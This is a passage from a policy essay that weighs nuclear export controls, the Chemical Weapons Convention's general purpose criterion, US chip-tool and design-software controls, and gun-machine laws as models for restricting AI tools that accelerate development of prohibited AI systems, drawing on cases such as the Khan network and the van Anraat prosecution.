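The entry exempts some machines of little use for weapons, such as tools that can only make gears or crankshafts, and large milling machines with poor accuracy. A manufacturer whose milling machine falls just outside the threshold, scoring between 6 and 8 micrometres, should confirm the figure every 18 months, which makes it harder to improve a model quietly after classifying it.

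The manufacturer then applies for a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) tell officials to check whether the machine suits the declared use and whether that use suits the buyer. A pump factory with plausible orders would pass, but a trading company with no workshop should not. Officials also consider whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases or obtained goods secretly, and whether its country has safeguards and adequate export controls. The buyer states where and how it will use the machine and promises not to use it for nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier's government should also obtain the right to approve any resale to a third country.

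Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, and no other member should approve the same sale without first consulting the one that refused. This stops a buyer from simply trying the next country.

Refusals are rare. The group reports that its members have turned down few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Most buyers of precision machine tools have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so officials can concentrate on a small number of suspicious orders.

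### When the machine is not on the list

If the five machines had averaged 7 micrometres, the list would not cover them. The sale might still need a licence under a catch-all clause, an end-use control that covers unlisted items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks members to require a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended, even in part, for a "nuclear explosive activity". That term covers the research, design, testing and manufacture of a bomb or its components.

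The catch-all clause mentions only explosives, whereas the rule for listed goods also requires officials to consider whether the buyer might use a machine in an unsafeguarded enrichment plant. Read literally, the clause would require a licence for an unlisted machine bound for a secret centrifuge workshop only if the centrifuges served a bomb programme. Officials could probably infer that purpose from the secrecy, but an exporter might not know that the workshop exists.

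The main limit of any catch-all clause is that it depends on someone knowing about the intended use. A manufacturer can't check a customer's intentions the way it checks a machine's accuracy in its own factory. The guidelines leave the details to national law. In the European Union, an exporter needs a licence once the authorities have warned it about a possible weapons use, and it must tell them if it knows of such a use itself. An exporter that has no suspicions and has received no warning can ship the machine.

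### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the parts suppliers. Pakistan's agents then bought components separately across Europe, including Swiss vacuum valves and British frequency changers, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain tightened its controls on frequency changers only after some had shipped. As in Iraq's case, the guidelines of the time had no dual-use list.

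That excuse does not apply to the centrifuge technology that Khan and his associates later supplied to Iran, North Korea and Libya, because they kept supplying it for more than a decade after the group adopted Part 2. In October 2003, Western governments had the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made them for a buyer in Dubai. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, the company believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

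Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG. The network got around the suppliers' lists by having parts made in a country that did not apply them and giving the manufacturer an innocent explanation.

Governments changed several rules in response to the network or soon after its exposure. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The NSG added its catch-all clause the same year. The group lists the clause among its responses to "major non-proliferation crises". It does not name the crisis, but the network's exposure a few months earlier is the most likely one. In 2005 the group made the quality of a buyer country's export controls a factor in licensing dual-use goods. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010.

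Some of these promises are hard to check. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* records a May 2016 letter in which Pakistan promises to follow both parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines. The NSG welcomes such declarations from non-members, but neither the group nor its members verify them.

### How much of this would work for AI software

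Nuclear export controls depend on few suppliers, physical goods, measurable thresholds and inspectable end users. AI software meets some of these conditions, and which ones depends on the tool.

A handful of companies supply the most advanced general models, much as a few countries once dominated precision machine tools. Narrow optimisers are easier to obtain, as the San Diego team's rebuilding of AlphaChip suggests. An optimiser that any engineer can rebuild or download would hardly count as controllable by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's standard.

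The Dual-Use List includes software. One entry covers programs that turn ordinary electronics into a controller for machine tools. Another covers software and codes that release the full performance of a frequency changer, so that a seller cannot ship a restricted version and unlock it later. An AI rule could adapt that entry to cover tools whose developers have only switched off a dangerous ability. But the guidelines exempt software that shops sell freely and users can install themselves, as well as anything "in the public domain", which means anything people may pass on without restriction. If a legislature copied this wording, it would exempt freely shareable AI models and published training algorithms, and such an algorithm might save more computation than any tool on the list.

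A catch-all clause might work better for software that stays on its developer's servers than it does for milling machines. A company that hosts a model can see what customers ask it to do and can cut them off, while a machine-tool maker cannot see how its product is used once it ships. Customers could still disguise their jobs or split them up.

Thresholds are harder to set for AI tools than for machine tools. A machine tool's positioning accuracy stays much the same from one factory to another, but how much an AI tool speeds up research depends on the people and computers around it. Even METR could give only a wide range for the speedup at Anthropic. A regulator could instead test how much an optimiser speeds up a fixed set of training programs. That would give a clear number for a narrow tool, but it would miss most of what general coding agents do. The Trigger List's test of design has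 the same weakness, since it would catch a program written specifically to speed up AI training but not a general agent that does the same job.

Any threshold would also need frequent revision, because AI coding tools can change a great deal within a few months. The NSG agrees on changes once a year and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years, and national law can take much longer to adopt them. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, issued a rule that was still implementing changes from the group's 2005 meeting.

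Nuclear controls also have a second line of defence. A country that obtains a forbidden milling machine still needs uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and IAEA inspectors keep account of those materials. The inspectors can miss secret sites, as they did in Iraq, but a bomb requires the materials however good the machine tools are. The nearest equivalent in AI is control of the specialised chips that a frontier training run requires, but tools that evade the first control weaken this one by making training more efficient, so that a run needs fewer chips. AI also has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA. METR's study of Anthropic came closer than most, but the company agreed to it voluntarily.

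Export controls apply when a seller transfers an item to a foreign buyer, so even a perfect export control would miss the cases that matter most so far, which involve companies using their own tools. Google used AlphaEvolve in its own data centres, and Anthropic uses Claude on its own code. To cover such cases, a government would have to require a licence to use a tool in AI development, even when the user had built the tool. It would also have to detect that use without a sale, shipment or customs form to alert it.

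## The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make, keep or transfer chemical weapons. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends mainly on what its owner intends to do with it. Because the ban applies even when nothing is sold, a similar rule for AI could cover a company that uses its own tools.

### How an ordinary chemical becomes a weapon

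Article II of the convention, as published by the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines toxic chemicals and precursors. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical. Both are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

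The Convention permits a broad range of purposes, including industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

An owner's intention must therefore be lawful, and the kind and amount of chemical must fit it. Inspectors can check the second condition without knowing what the owner really intends. On a literal reading, a stock far larger than the owner's business could use is a chemical weapon even if nobody can prove what the owner planned.

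Because the definition doesn't depend on a list, it covers substances that the negotiators never considered. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the organisation, explains that it covers any chemical intended for weapons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, that family of chemicals was not on the treaty's lists, and members added it only the following year. The agent was already a chemical weapon because nobody could claim a permitted purpose for it. Chlorine is still not on the lists, since water companies and plastics makers use huge amounts of it, but the definition covers it when it is used as a weapon. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018.

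The treaty treats equipment differently. Equipment for using chemical munitions counts as a weapon only if it was specifically designed for that job, much like items on the nuclear Trigger List. Equipment for making chemicals falls under a separate definition of a production facility, which depends on use as well as design. An ordinary reaction vessel can become part of such a facility once someone uses it for the final stage of making a nerve agent.

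### What the lists add

The treaty has control lists, called schedules, which determine who must report and admit inspectors, but the general ban does not depend on them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses outside weapons, and each country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers risky chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. The criteria for Schedule 3 include past use as a weapon and large-scale commercial production, according to the *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

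| Chemical | Country must declare a plant above | Routine inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol and other Schedule 2 precursors | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Phosgene and other Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Trade controls also follow the schedules, as the WTO notes in its account of the treaty. If a dangerous chemical is missing from the schedules, inspectors and customs officers may overlook it, but making it into a weapon is still illegal. As a partial remedy, a member country that doubts another's compliance can have the OPCW ask for clarification about any activity, declared or not, as a briefing to Hong Kong's Legislative Council explains.

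Thiodiglycol shows how the two layers work together. Manufacturers use it in inks and textile dyeing, but it is also the last precursor in a common way of making mustard gas, which burns skin, eyes and lungs. Suppose an ink company uses five tonnes a year. Its purpose is lawful and the amount fits its output, so its country only has to declare the plant. If the company starts buying 400 tonnes a year without selling more ink, it passes the threshold for inspection, and the inspectors will find 395 tonnes more than it needs for ink. Most of the stock no longer qualifies for the exception, even though the chemical is the same.

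### Helping someone else

A supplier can break the treaty's rules without handling a toxic chemical. Article I, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids each member to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. It binds governments, and a later article requires them to make the same conduct a crime for people and companies. The ban on assistance could apply to an engineer who gives advice, a bank that lends money, or a firm that sells an ordinary pump, if they are helping someone make chemical weapons.

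Article I doesn't specify what the helper must know. National criminal law generally does, because few legislatures would imprison someone for selling a pump without knowing the customer's secret purpose. The Dutch prosecution of Frans van Anraat is the best-known case on how much a supplier of a lawful chemical has to know. The courts tried him for complicity in war crimes rather than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force almost a decade after his last delivery. Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) reports that Dutch law required no special export licence for thiodiglycol, a chemical he supplied, until early 1985.

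### What the courts found about van Anraat

Van Anraat was a Dutch trader who bought thiodiglycol in Japan and the United States and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Between mid-1985 and early 1988 he delivered at least 1,116 tonnes in 20 shipments. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he was Iraq's only supplier after 1984. Iraq made the chemical into mustard gas and used it against Iranians and its own Kurdish population, including in the March 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed thousands of civilians.

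In Hoge Raad (2009), the Dutch Supreme Court explained that an accessory must intend to provide the opportunity or means, and that his intent must extend to the crime that someone else commits with them. For the crime, Dutch law accepts conditional intent, which the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* describes as knowingly accepting a reasonable chance that something will happen. Van Anraat didn't have to want the attacks, and the appeal court assumed that he cared only about the money.

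The appeal court found more than conditional intent. It concluded that by 1986 at the latest, and probably during 1984, he knew that Iraq would make mustard gas from his deliveries. Since Iraq was at war, he also knew that it would use the gas "in the ordinary course of events". The evidence was of several kinds:

- **Quantity.** An expert witness testified that inspectors had not found a single factory in Iraq equipped to make textile dye or printing ink. Over 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol therefore had no plausible civilian use.
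- **Buyer.** The customer on paper was a state oil-refining body, but its name served as cover for the weapons plant at Al Muthanna. Van Anraat knew the men who ran the plant and visited one of them at his office.
- **Concealment.** In September 1984 his Japanese trading partner telexed that a "necessary lie" was acceptable. Van Anraat then advised the Iraqi buyer to describe a chemical as a fuel additive bound for Trieste in Italy.
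- **Warnings.** The partner testified that he and the Japanese manufacturers had told van Anraat that the chemicals could be turned into poison gas.
- **Persistence.** In May 1988, seven weeks after Halabja, he was still trying to ship more.

The court also had to decide whether his help had contributed enough to the attacks. Under Dutch law, help need only have made the crime easier. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the presiding judge at the first trial had rejected the argument that the attacks would have happened anyway. That reasoning would matter for AI, where a toolmaker could truthfully argue that its product saved a developer only 1% of the training time.

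The first court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in December 2005. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Supreme Court cut six months from the sentence because the case had lasted so long. He knew enough to be an accessory to the gas attacks, but the first court and the appeal court both acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The first court found no proof that he knew, when he made the deliveries, that he was contributing to attacks meant to destroy the Kurdish population.

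### The difficulty of proving a purpose

A test of purpose requires someone to establish the purpose, and people with unlawful plans lie about them. The van Anraat case supports the usual reply, that quantity, buyer and concealment are evidence of purpose. Together they left little doubt about the purpose, though each alone had an innocent explanation. A large order might be for resale, an oil ministry might need chemicals, and traders often hide their sources from competitors.

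But the prosecutors had help that a regulator can't count on. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors spent years examining Iraq's chemical weapons programme and collecting its records. The courts relied on those records, the telexes and testimony from people who had worked in the programme. The first verdict punished a supplier and may have frightened others, but it came 17 years after Halabja, too late to stop any of the attacks.

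Even with all those records, the chemicals were hard to trace. Van Anraat had also supplied a large share of Iraq's stock of a precursor for tabun, a nerve agent. The appeal court acquitted him over that precursor because Iraq had used less than half of the stock, and nobody could show that his share had gone into weapons fired in battle.

The same problem arose when the state tried to recover his profits. Prosecutors asked for about €1.09 million from the thiodiglycol sales, but The Hague District Court (2010) ordered him to pay €3,493. Under the old law that applied, the court could take only the profit on chemicals used in the nine attacks to which he had been an accessory. The judges estimated the number of bombs from witness statements, counting four for the village of Zewa and 16 for Halabja.

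Quantity is good evidence of purpose only where lawful demand is small. Iraq had no dye industry to use thiodiglycol, so 1,100 tonnes of it stood out. A government that wants chlorine for weapons can take it from a water-treatment supply without changing the totals much. Quantity is also poor evidence in the case of an assassin, who may need less than a gram.

### A parallel clause for AI

A clause modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could sit alongside the three-property rule and read as follows:

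> 1. Any AI tool, algorithm, training code or chip design that can contribute, at any stage, to building a banned system is prohibited, unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and its type and scale of use fit those purposes.
> 2. Permitted purposes include building, improving and using AI systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and research into AI safety.
> 3. No one may knowingly help, encourage or induce another person to build a banned system.

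Under the first paragraph, the hypothetical company's optimiser would become unlawful as soon as the company intended to use it to make a banned system affordable, long before the final training run. Making that run more efficient would not help the company, because the clause has no computing cap. An identical optimiser at a phone maker would remain lawful.

The third paragraph would apply to toolmakers. A company that offers a coding agent to millions of customers would be liable if it kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was building a banned system, but not merely because a customer misused the agent. The word "knowingly" gives suppliers a reason to avoid finding out, so a legislature might prefer the Dutch standard, under which a supplier who recognises a real chance of the crime and carries on is also guilty.

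Purpose might be easy to prove at first, because several leading AI companies openly say they want to build AGI. They would presumably stop saying so once it could serve as evidence. A company could also describe almost any capability work as safety research. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exception for protective work, but it limits the most dangerous chemicals to one tonne per country. An AI law could likewise cap the computation available for the riskiest safety experiments.

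The clause has a deeper problem with companies that have no unlawful purpose. Gradually improving an ink does not turn it into mustard gas, but an AI company could use permitted tools to improve a permitted assistant, repeat this several times, and end up with a system strong in all three properties without planning to. The purpose test would not catch this, because the company's stated purpose would be true. For chemical plants, the treaty has a narrow exemption for unintended production. A plant that unavoidably produces a weapons chemical as a by-product is not a weapons facility if the by-product stays within 3% of output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. An AI law would need a comparable duty to test each new model and report any that came close to the prohibited threshold.

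### What would play the part of "types and quantities"?

The nearest equivalent to a quantity of chemicals is the amount of computation someone uses a tool on. A company that claims to be building a narrow model like AlphaFold, but reserves enough chips for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, has reserved about 20 million times the computation it needs. That is at least as suspicious as buying dye ingredients without having a dye factory.

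Such a comparison would work poorly against the largest developers. Training a passive oracle, which the three-property rule permits, may take as much computation as training a banned agent. A company with a lawful oracle project could therefore plausibly justify nearly any number of chips. As algorithms improve, a quantity that is suspicious today could also look ordinary.

In those cases, a regulator could learn more from the type of work. A developer that trains its model on thousands of practice tasks, each rewarding hours of unsupervised action, would struggle to explain them as part of an oracle project. An optimiser's evaluator would also be useful evidence, since it records exactly what the engineers wanted to improve. But a regulator could get this evidence only from inside the company, through inspections or a whistleblower. Many tools, such as a faster kernel for matrix multiplication,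 would not be evidence either way because they are equally useful for every kind of model.

Quantity is not a useful measure for the tools. Van Anraat needed 20 shipments to deliver his chemical, and each gave him another chance to learn what Iraq was doing and stop. A seller can deliver a training algorithm once, as a single file, before having any reason for suspicion. If the buyer's plan comes out only later, the seller made the sale without knowing of it and has nothing left to withhold. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers is closer to van Anraat's position, because it continues to supply the tool every day.

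## Export controls on chip-making machines and design software

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few countries supply the machines and software needed to make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted Chinese access to these tools, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted many of the machines. This is the closest precedent for a rule on permitted tools, because the restricted tools are dual-use and several steps away from the AI systems that worry the US government. Most of the US rules also avoid the hardest task under the Chemical Weapons Convention, proving a purpose, because they depend on what a factory can make, whatever its owners plan to do with the chips.

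These were the main rules in late 2026:

| Control | A supplier needs a licence when |
|---|---|
| Listed machines (United States, Netherlands, Japan) | The machine meets a technical threshold |
| Advanced-chip factories (United States) | Any item under US jurisdiction will help make chips at a factory in China that makes advanced ones |
| Chinese toolmakers (United States) | A listed item will help make chip-making machines in China |
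| US persons (United States) | An American delivers or services foreign-made items for an advanced-chip factory |
| Gate-all-around design software (United States) | The maker specially designed the software for chips with that type of transistor |
| Other design software (United States) | The customer will use it for an advanced chip that a factory in China will make |
| Data centres (United States) | AI chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies |

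### A test of what the factory makes

American law already required US citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting foreign weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew their work contributed to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for American help with the most advanced chips "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined". It explains that Chinese policy removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a supplier often can't tell which goods will end up in a weapon. The bureau justified the rules as a whole partly by China's use of AI for military planning, autonomous weapons systems and surveillance.

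The control on advanced-chip factories applies the same idea to goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, as amended in January 2025, covers China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. If a factory there makes advanced chips, an exporter needs a licence for anything it knows the factory will use in chip production, even an ordinary pump that appears on no list. Logic chips, which do calculations, count as advanced from the 16- or 14-nanometre generation onwards. (These figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

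Under many purpose tests, a supplier is safer not asking questions, but this rule removes much of that advantage. An exporter that knows a factory makes chips, but not how advanced they are, still needs a licence for any equipment, material, software or technology in the electronics section of the control list.

The control also requires a licence to export a listed item to China if someone there will use it to develop or make chip-making machines. Such an item is three steps from an AI model, because it helps make a machine, which makes a chip, which trains the model. An optimiser that speeds up training code is only one step away.

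Officials normally refuse applications for Chinese-owned factories and approve them for factories in China that belong to American or allied companies. When a foreign product outside the rule's reach does the same job, they decide case by case, presumably because after a refusal the American seller would lose the sale and the factory could buy the foreign product instead.

A legislature could copy the factory test for AI. Once a company's training runs passed a set size, it would need a licence for any tool it used in AI development, narrow or general. The weak point would be algorithms, because a small laboratory below the threshold could use permitted tools to find a more efficient training method and send it to a large one. A chip factory can't transfer its capability so easily.

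### Help from US persons

Some of the people who install and repair chip-making machines are American. The US-persons rule, as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, applies to foreign-made items that other US controls don't cover. An American needs a licence to authorise or carry out a delivery of such items to a Chinese company's advanced-chip factory, or to service them afterwards. Clerical staff who only do the paperwork are exempt.

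Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a listed allied country are also exempt, unless the company is majority Chinese-owned. An American engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, can therefore repair a Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese factory without a licence under this rule, but would need one if employed by the factory.

A comparable rule for AI would restrict what researchers may do for certain employers, and skilled researchers may be harder to replace than any single tool. But the US-persons rule for chips exempts published information, as the nuclear guidelines do, and it also exempts the results of fundamental research.

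### Which machines are on the lists

The most important machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, a process called lithography. In one exposure, the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print is

*k* × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. ASML, a Dutch company, sells immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water under the lens raises the aperture to 1.35, so these machines have a limit of about 36 nanometres. ASML is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The standard EUV model has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres.

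A factory can get finer patterns out of a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Every extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others. The control lists therefore base their limits for immersion machines on how accurately they align exposures, much as the nuclear list bases its limits for milling machines on how accurately they position the tool. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export immersion machines that align to within 1.5 nanometres.

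In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Japan added 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its export control list in July 2023.

The American list caught up in stages. The 2022 rule mainly added machines that deposit thin films of metal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) widened the list, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to an analysis on Mondaq. It also covered some less accurate Dutch immersion machines because they contained American parts, and the Dutch government began licensing those models itself a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) then added more equipment and extended US law to certain foreign-made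 machines that depend on American technology. It exempted machines from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press those two countries to go further. According to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), the Senate version would give allied governments 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, extendable by up to 90 days. If they did not, and the delay was harming national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign machines itself. Repairs and software updates at named Chinese factories would also need licences, which officials would normally refuse. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill and prefers to judge each export separately, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In December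 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

### Software that designs chips

Engineers lay out chips with electronic design automation software, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into an exact drawing for the factory. AlphaChip does part of that job. Two American companies and the American-based unit of Germany's Siemens supply most of the world's advanced design software, so the United States can restrict it largely by itself.

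The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors to the export control list, effective October 2022. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel that carries it. This gives better control of the current and lets manufacturers move to the 3-nanometre generation and beyond. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on the entry in December 2021.

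A program is on the list if its maker "specially designed" it for developing gate-all-around chips and also for either turning a circuit's description into a finished layout or optimising power or timing.

This entry restricts a design tool because of what the tool can design, as a control list for AI optimisers would have to do. The entry was hard to define. The bureau acknowledged that design programs differ in their features, not in the type of chip they are for, and that some may be better than others at gate-all-around circuits. Because the details may be trade secrets, it "can be difficult to ascertain" whether a program meets the test. The bureau asked the industry which features mattered, suggesting routing, timing and heat management, and delayed the entry by 60 days to get answers. A regulator of AI tools would have to ask similar questions about coding agents, and would depend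 on the companies that sell them for the answers.

Under the factory rule, a supplier now needs a licence for any chip-design software, however ordinary, if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China. The supplier no longer has to decide what the program is specially good at, but it must find out what the customer is designing.

Customers can hide who they are. In July 2025 Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to selling design tools to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology and to pay more than $140 million. The US government had blacklisted the university in 2015 because of supercomputers that it linked to nuclear weapons work. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had reason to know who the customer was.

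The United States has also tried a much broader control. In late May 2025 the bureau told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens by letter that they needed licences to supply design software to China. The requirement covered ordinary tools as well as those for gate-all-around chips. On 2 July the bureau withdrew it as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its exports of rare earths. Six weeks was too short to show any effect on Chinese chips, but the episode shows that suppliers can cut off software customers within days, and that a government may trade a control away for something unrelated to its purpose.

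### From chips to the computing they provide

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier anywhere in the world has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The requirement can also arise after the sale, if the data centre later takes on Chinese customers. This rule comes closer to regulating use than the older controls do, but it still depends on who the customer is, and it doesn't limit how many chips an American developer may use.

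The same rule tightens a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are for AI data centres. A contract manufacturer that makes these chips needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption, most easily by working for a designer whom the US government has approved or whose home country qualifies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel isn't a qualifying country, so the rule immediately disrupts the work of Israeli designers who don't already have individual approval. A similar presumption for AI development would spare the government from proving that a company's optimiser was for a banned system, but it would also delay companies that had no plan to build one.

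The November rule also deleted the only entry for AI models on the US control list. The bureau had created the entry in January 2025 to cover the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Four months later, the bureau said it would not enforce the wider rule that contained the entry.

### What Chinese companies bought and made

The controls took effect over several years, which gave Chinese companies time to buy machines. These companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ puts purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled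 enough machines for three years of expansion.

More than half of the 340 machines therefore arrived after the Dutch licence rule took effect in September 2023, so a rush to beat the deadline explains only part of the buying. Much of it was probably lawful, because the lists left out the less accurate models or because governments granted licences.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest chip manufacturer, was making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, identified one from a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022 and a more complex one from a Huawei phone in September 2023. SMIC made both without EUV. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had also made its first 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines, in 2018. Withholding EUV could make such chips more expensive for SMIC to produce, but could not have stopped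 SMIC from making them.

The extra expense is considerable. Industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times think only about 40% of the advanced chips on a Chinese wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At half the yield, a factory has to process twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips, and every wafer needs extra exposures. SMIC still makes AI processors this way, including Huawei's Ascend 950. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their chips any further with their current tools.

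It is harder to estimate how many years the controls have set China back. TSMC began making 16-nanometre chips in volume in 2015, and SMIC reached the equivalent generation in late 2019, about four years later. At 7 nanometres the gap was about five years, measured to the release of the Huawei phone. Up to that point, the controls had added little to the existing lag. The gap has widened since, because TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 while SMIC was still refining its 7-nanometre process.

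Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in December 2024 that the lack of EUV would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. He has a commercial interest in that estimate, because an effective EUV ban weakens the case for restricting ASML's other machines. Nobody can observe how fast SMIC would have moved with EUV, so any figure for the delay is partly a guess. Restricting a few machines from a few suppliers has probably delayed China by several years at the most advanced level, but it has not stopped Chinese companies from making usable AI chips.

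### Do controls speed up substitutes?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would push China to develop competing technology faster. Bernstein's sales estimates give his argument some support, as they show Chinese suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in China rising from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Foreign toolmakers also lose revenue that funds the research keeping them ahead. Zhang reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025.

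John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China and sponsors the bill, replies that substitution will happen anyway. He told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. China did set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the American controls, but seven years later local toolmakers still had less than a tenth of the market. Their share grew much faster once Chinese factories had reason to fear losing foreign suppliers, so the controls probably sped up substitution.

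The controls may still be worthwhile despite that concession, because substitutes matter only once they work well enough. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If either date holds, blocking EUV sales in 2019 will have kept the technology from Chinese factories for about a decade.

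The dispute is sharpest over servicing. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns, which a ban on sales can't do. It would also remove much of the reason to leave those machines intact. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

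Design software does not wear out, so withholding support does less damage than it does with chip-making machines. Huawei lost access to American design tools by 2020 and announced in March 2023 that it and Chinese partners had built replacements for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. Yet the phone chip it released that year was a 7-nanometre design, below that range. Either Huawei had better tools than it had announced, or it was still using old copies of foreign ones. An AI company that had downloaded an optimiser before a ban could likewise keep running it.

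## Gun-making machines and DNA synthesizers that must refuse certain jobs

Export controls mostly apply when a machine is sold and do little about one that is already in someone's workshop. American states face this problem with homemade guns. California first banned machines whose main function is making firearms. California and New York have since passed laws that could require ordinary 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already refuse dangerous orders. An AI developer could likewise train a permitted tool to refuse work on a banned system.

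### Machines whose main function is making guns

A computer-controlled milling machine can cut gun parts as easily as bicycle parts. California's main rules for these machines and for 3D printers are in *Penal Code section 29185* (Public.Law). It is a crime for anyone but a state-licensed manufacturer to use one to make a firearm. If a machine's "sole or primary function" is making firearms, nobody may sell it to an unlicensed person in the state, and an unlicensed person may not own it. An unlicensed person may still own an ordinary mill.

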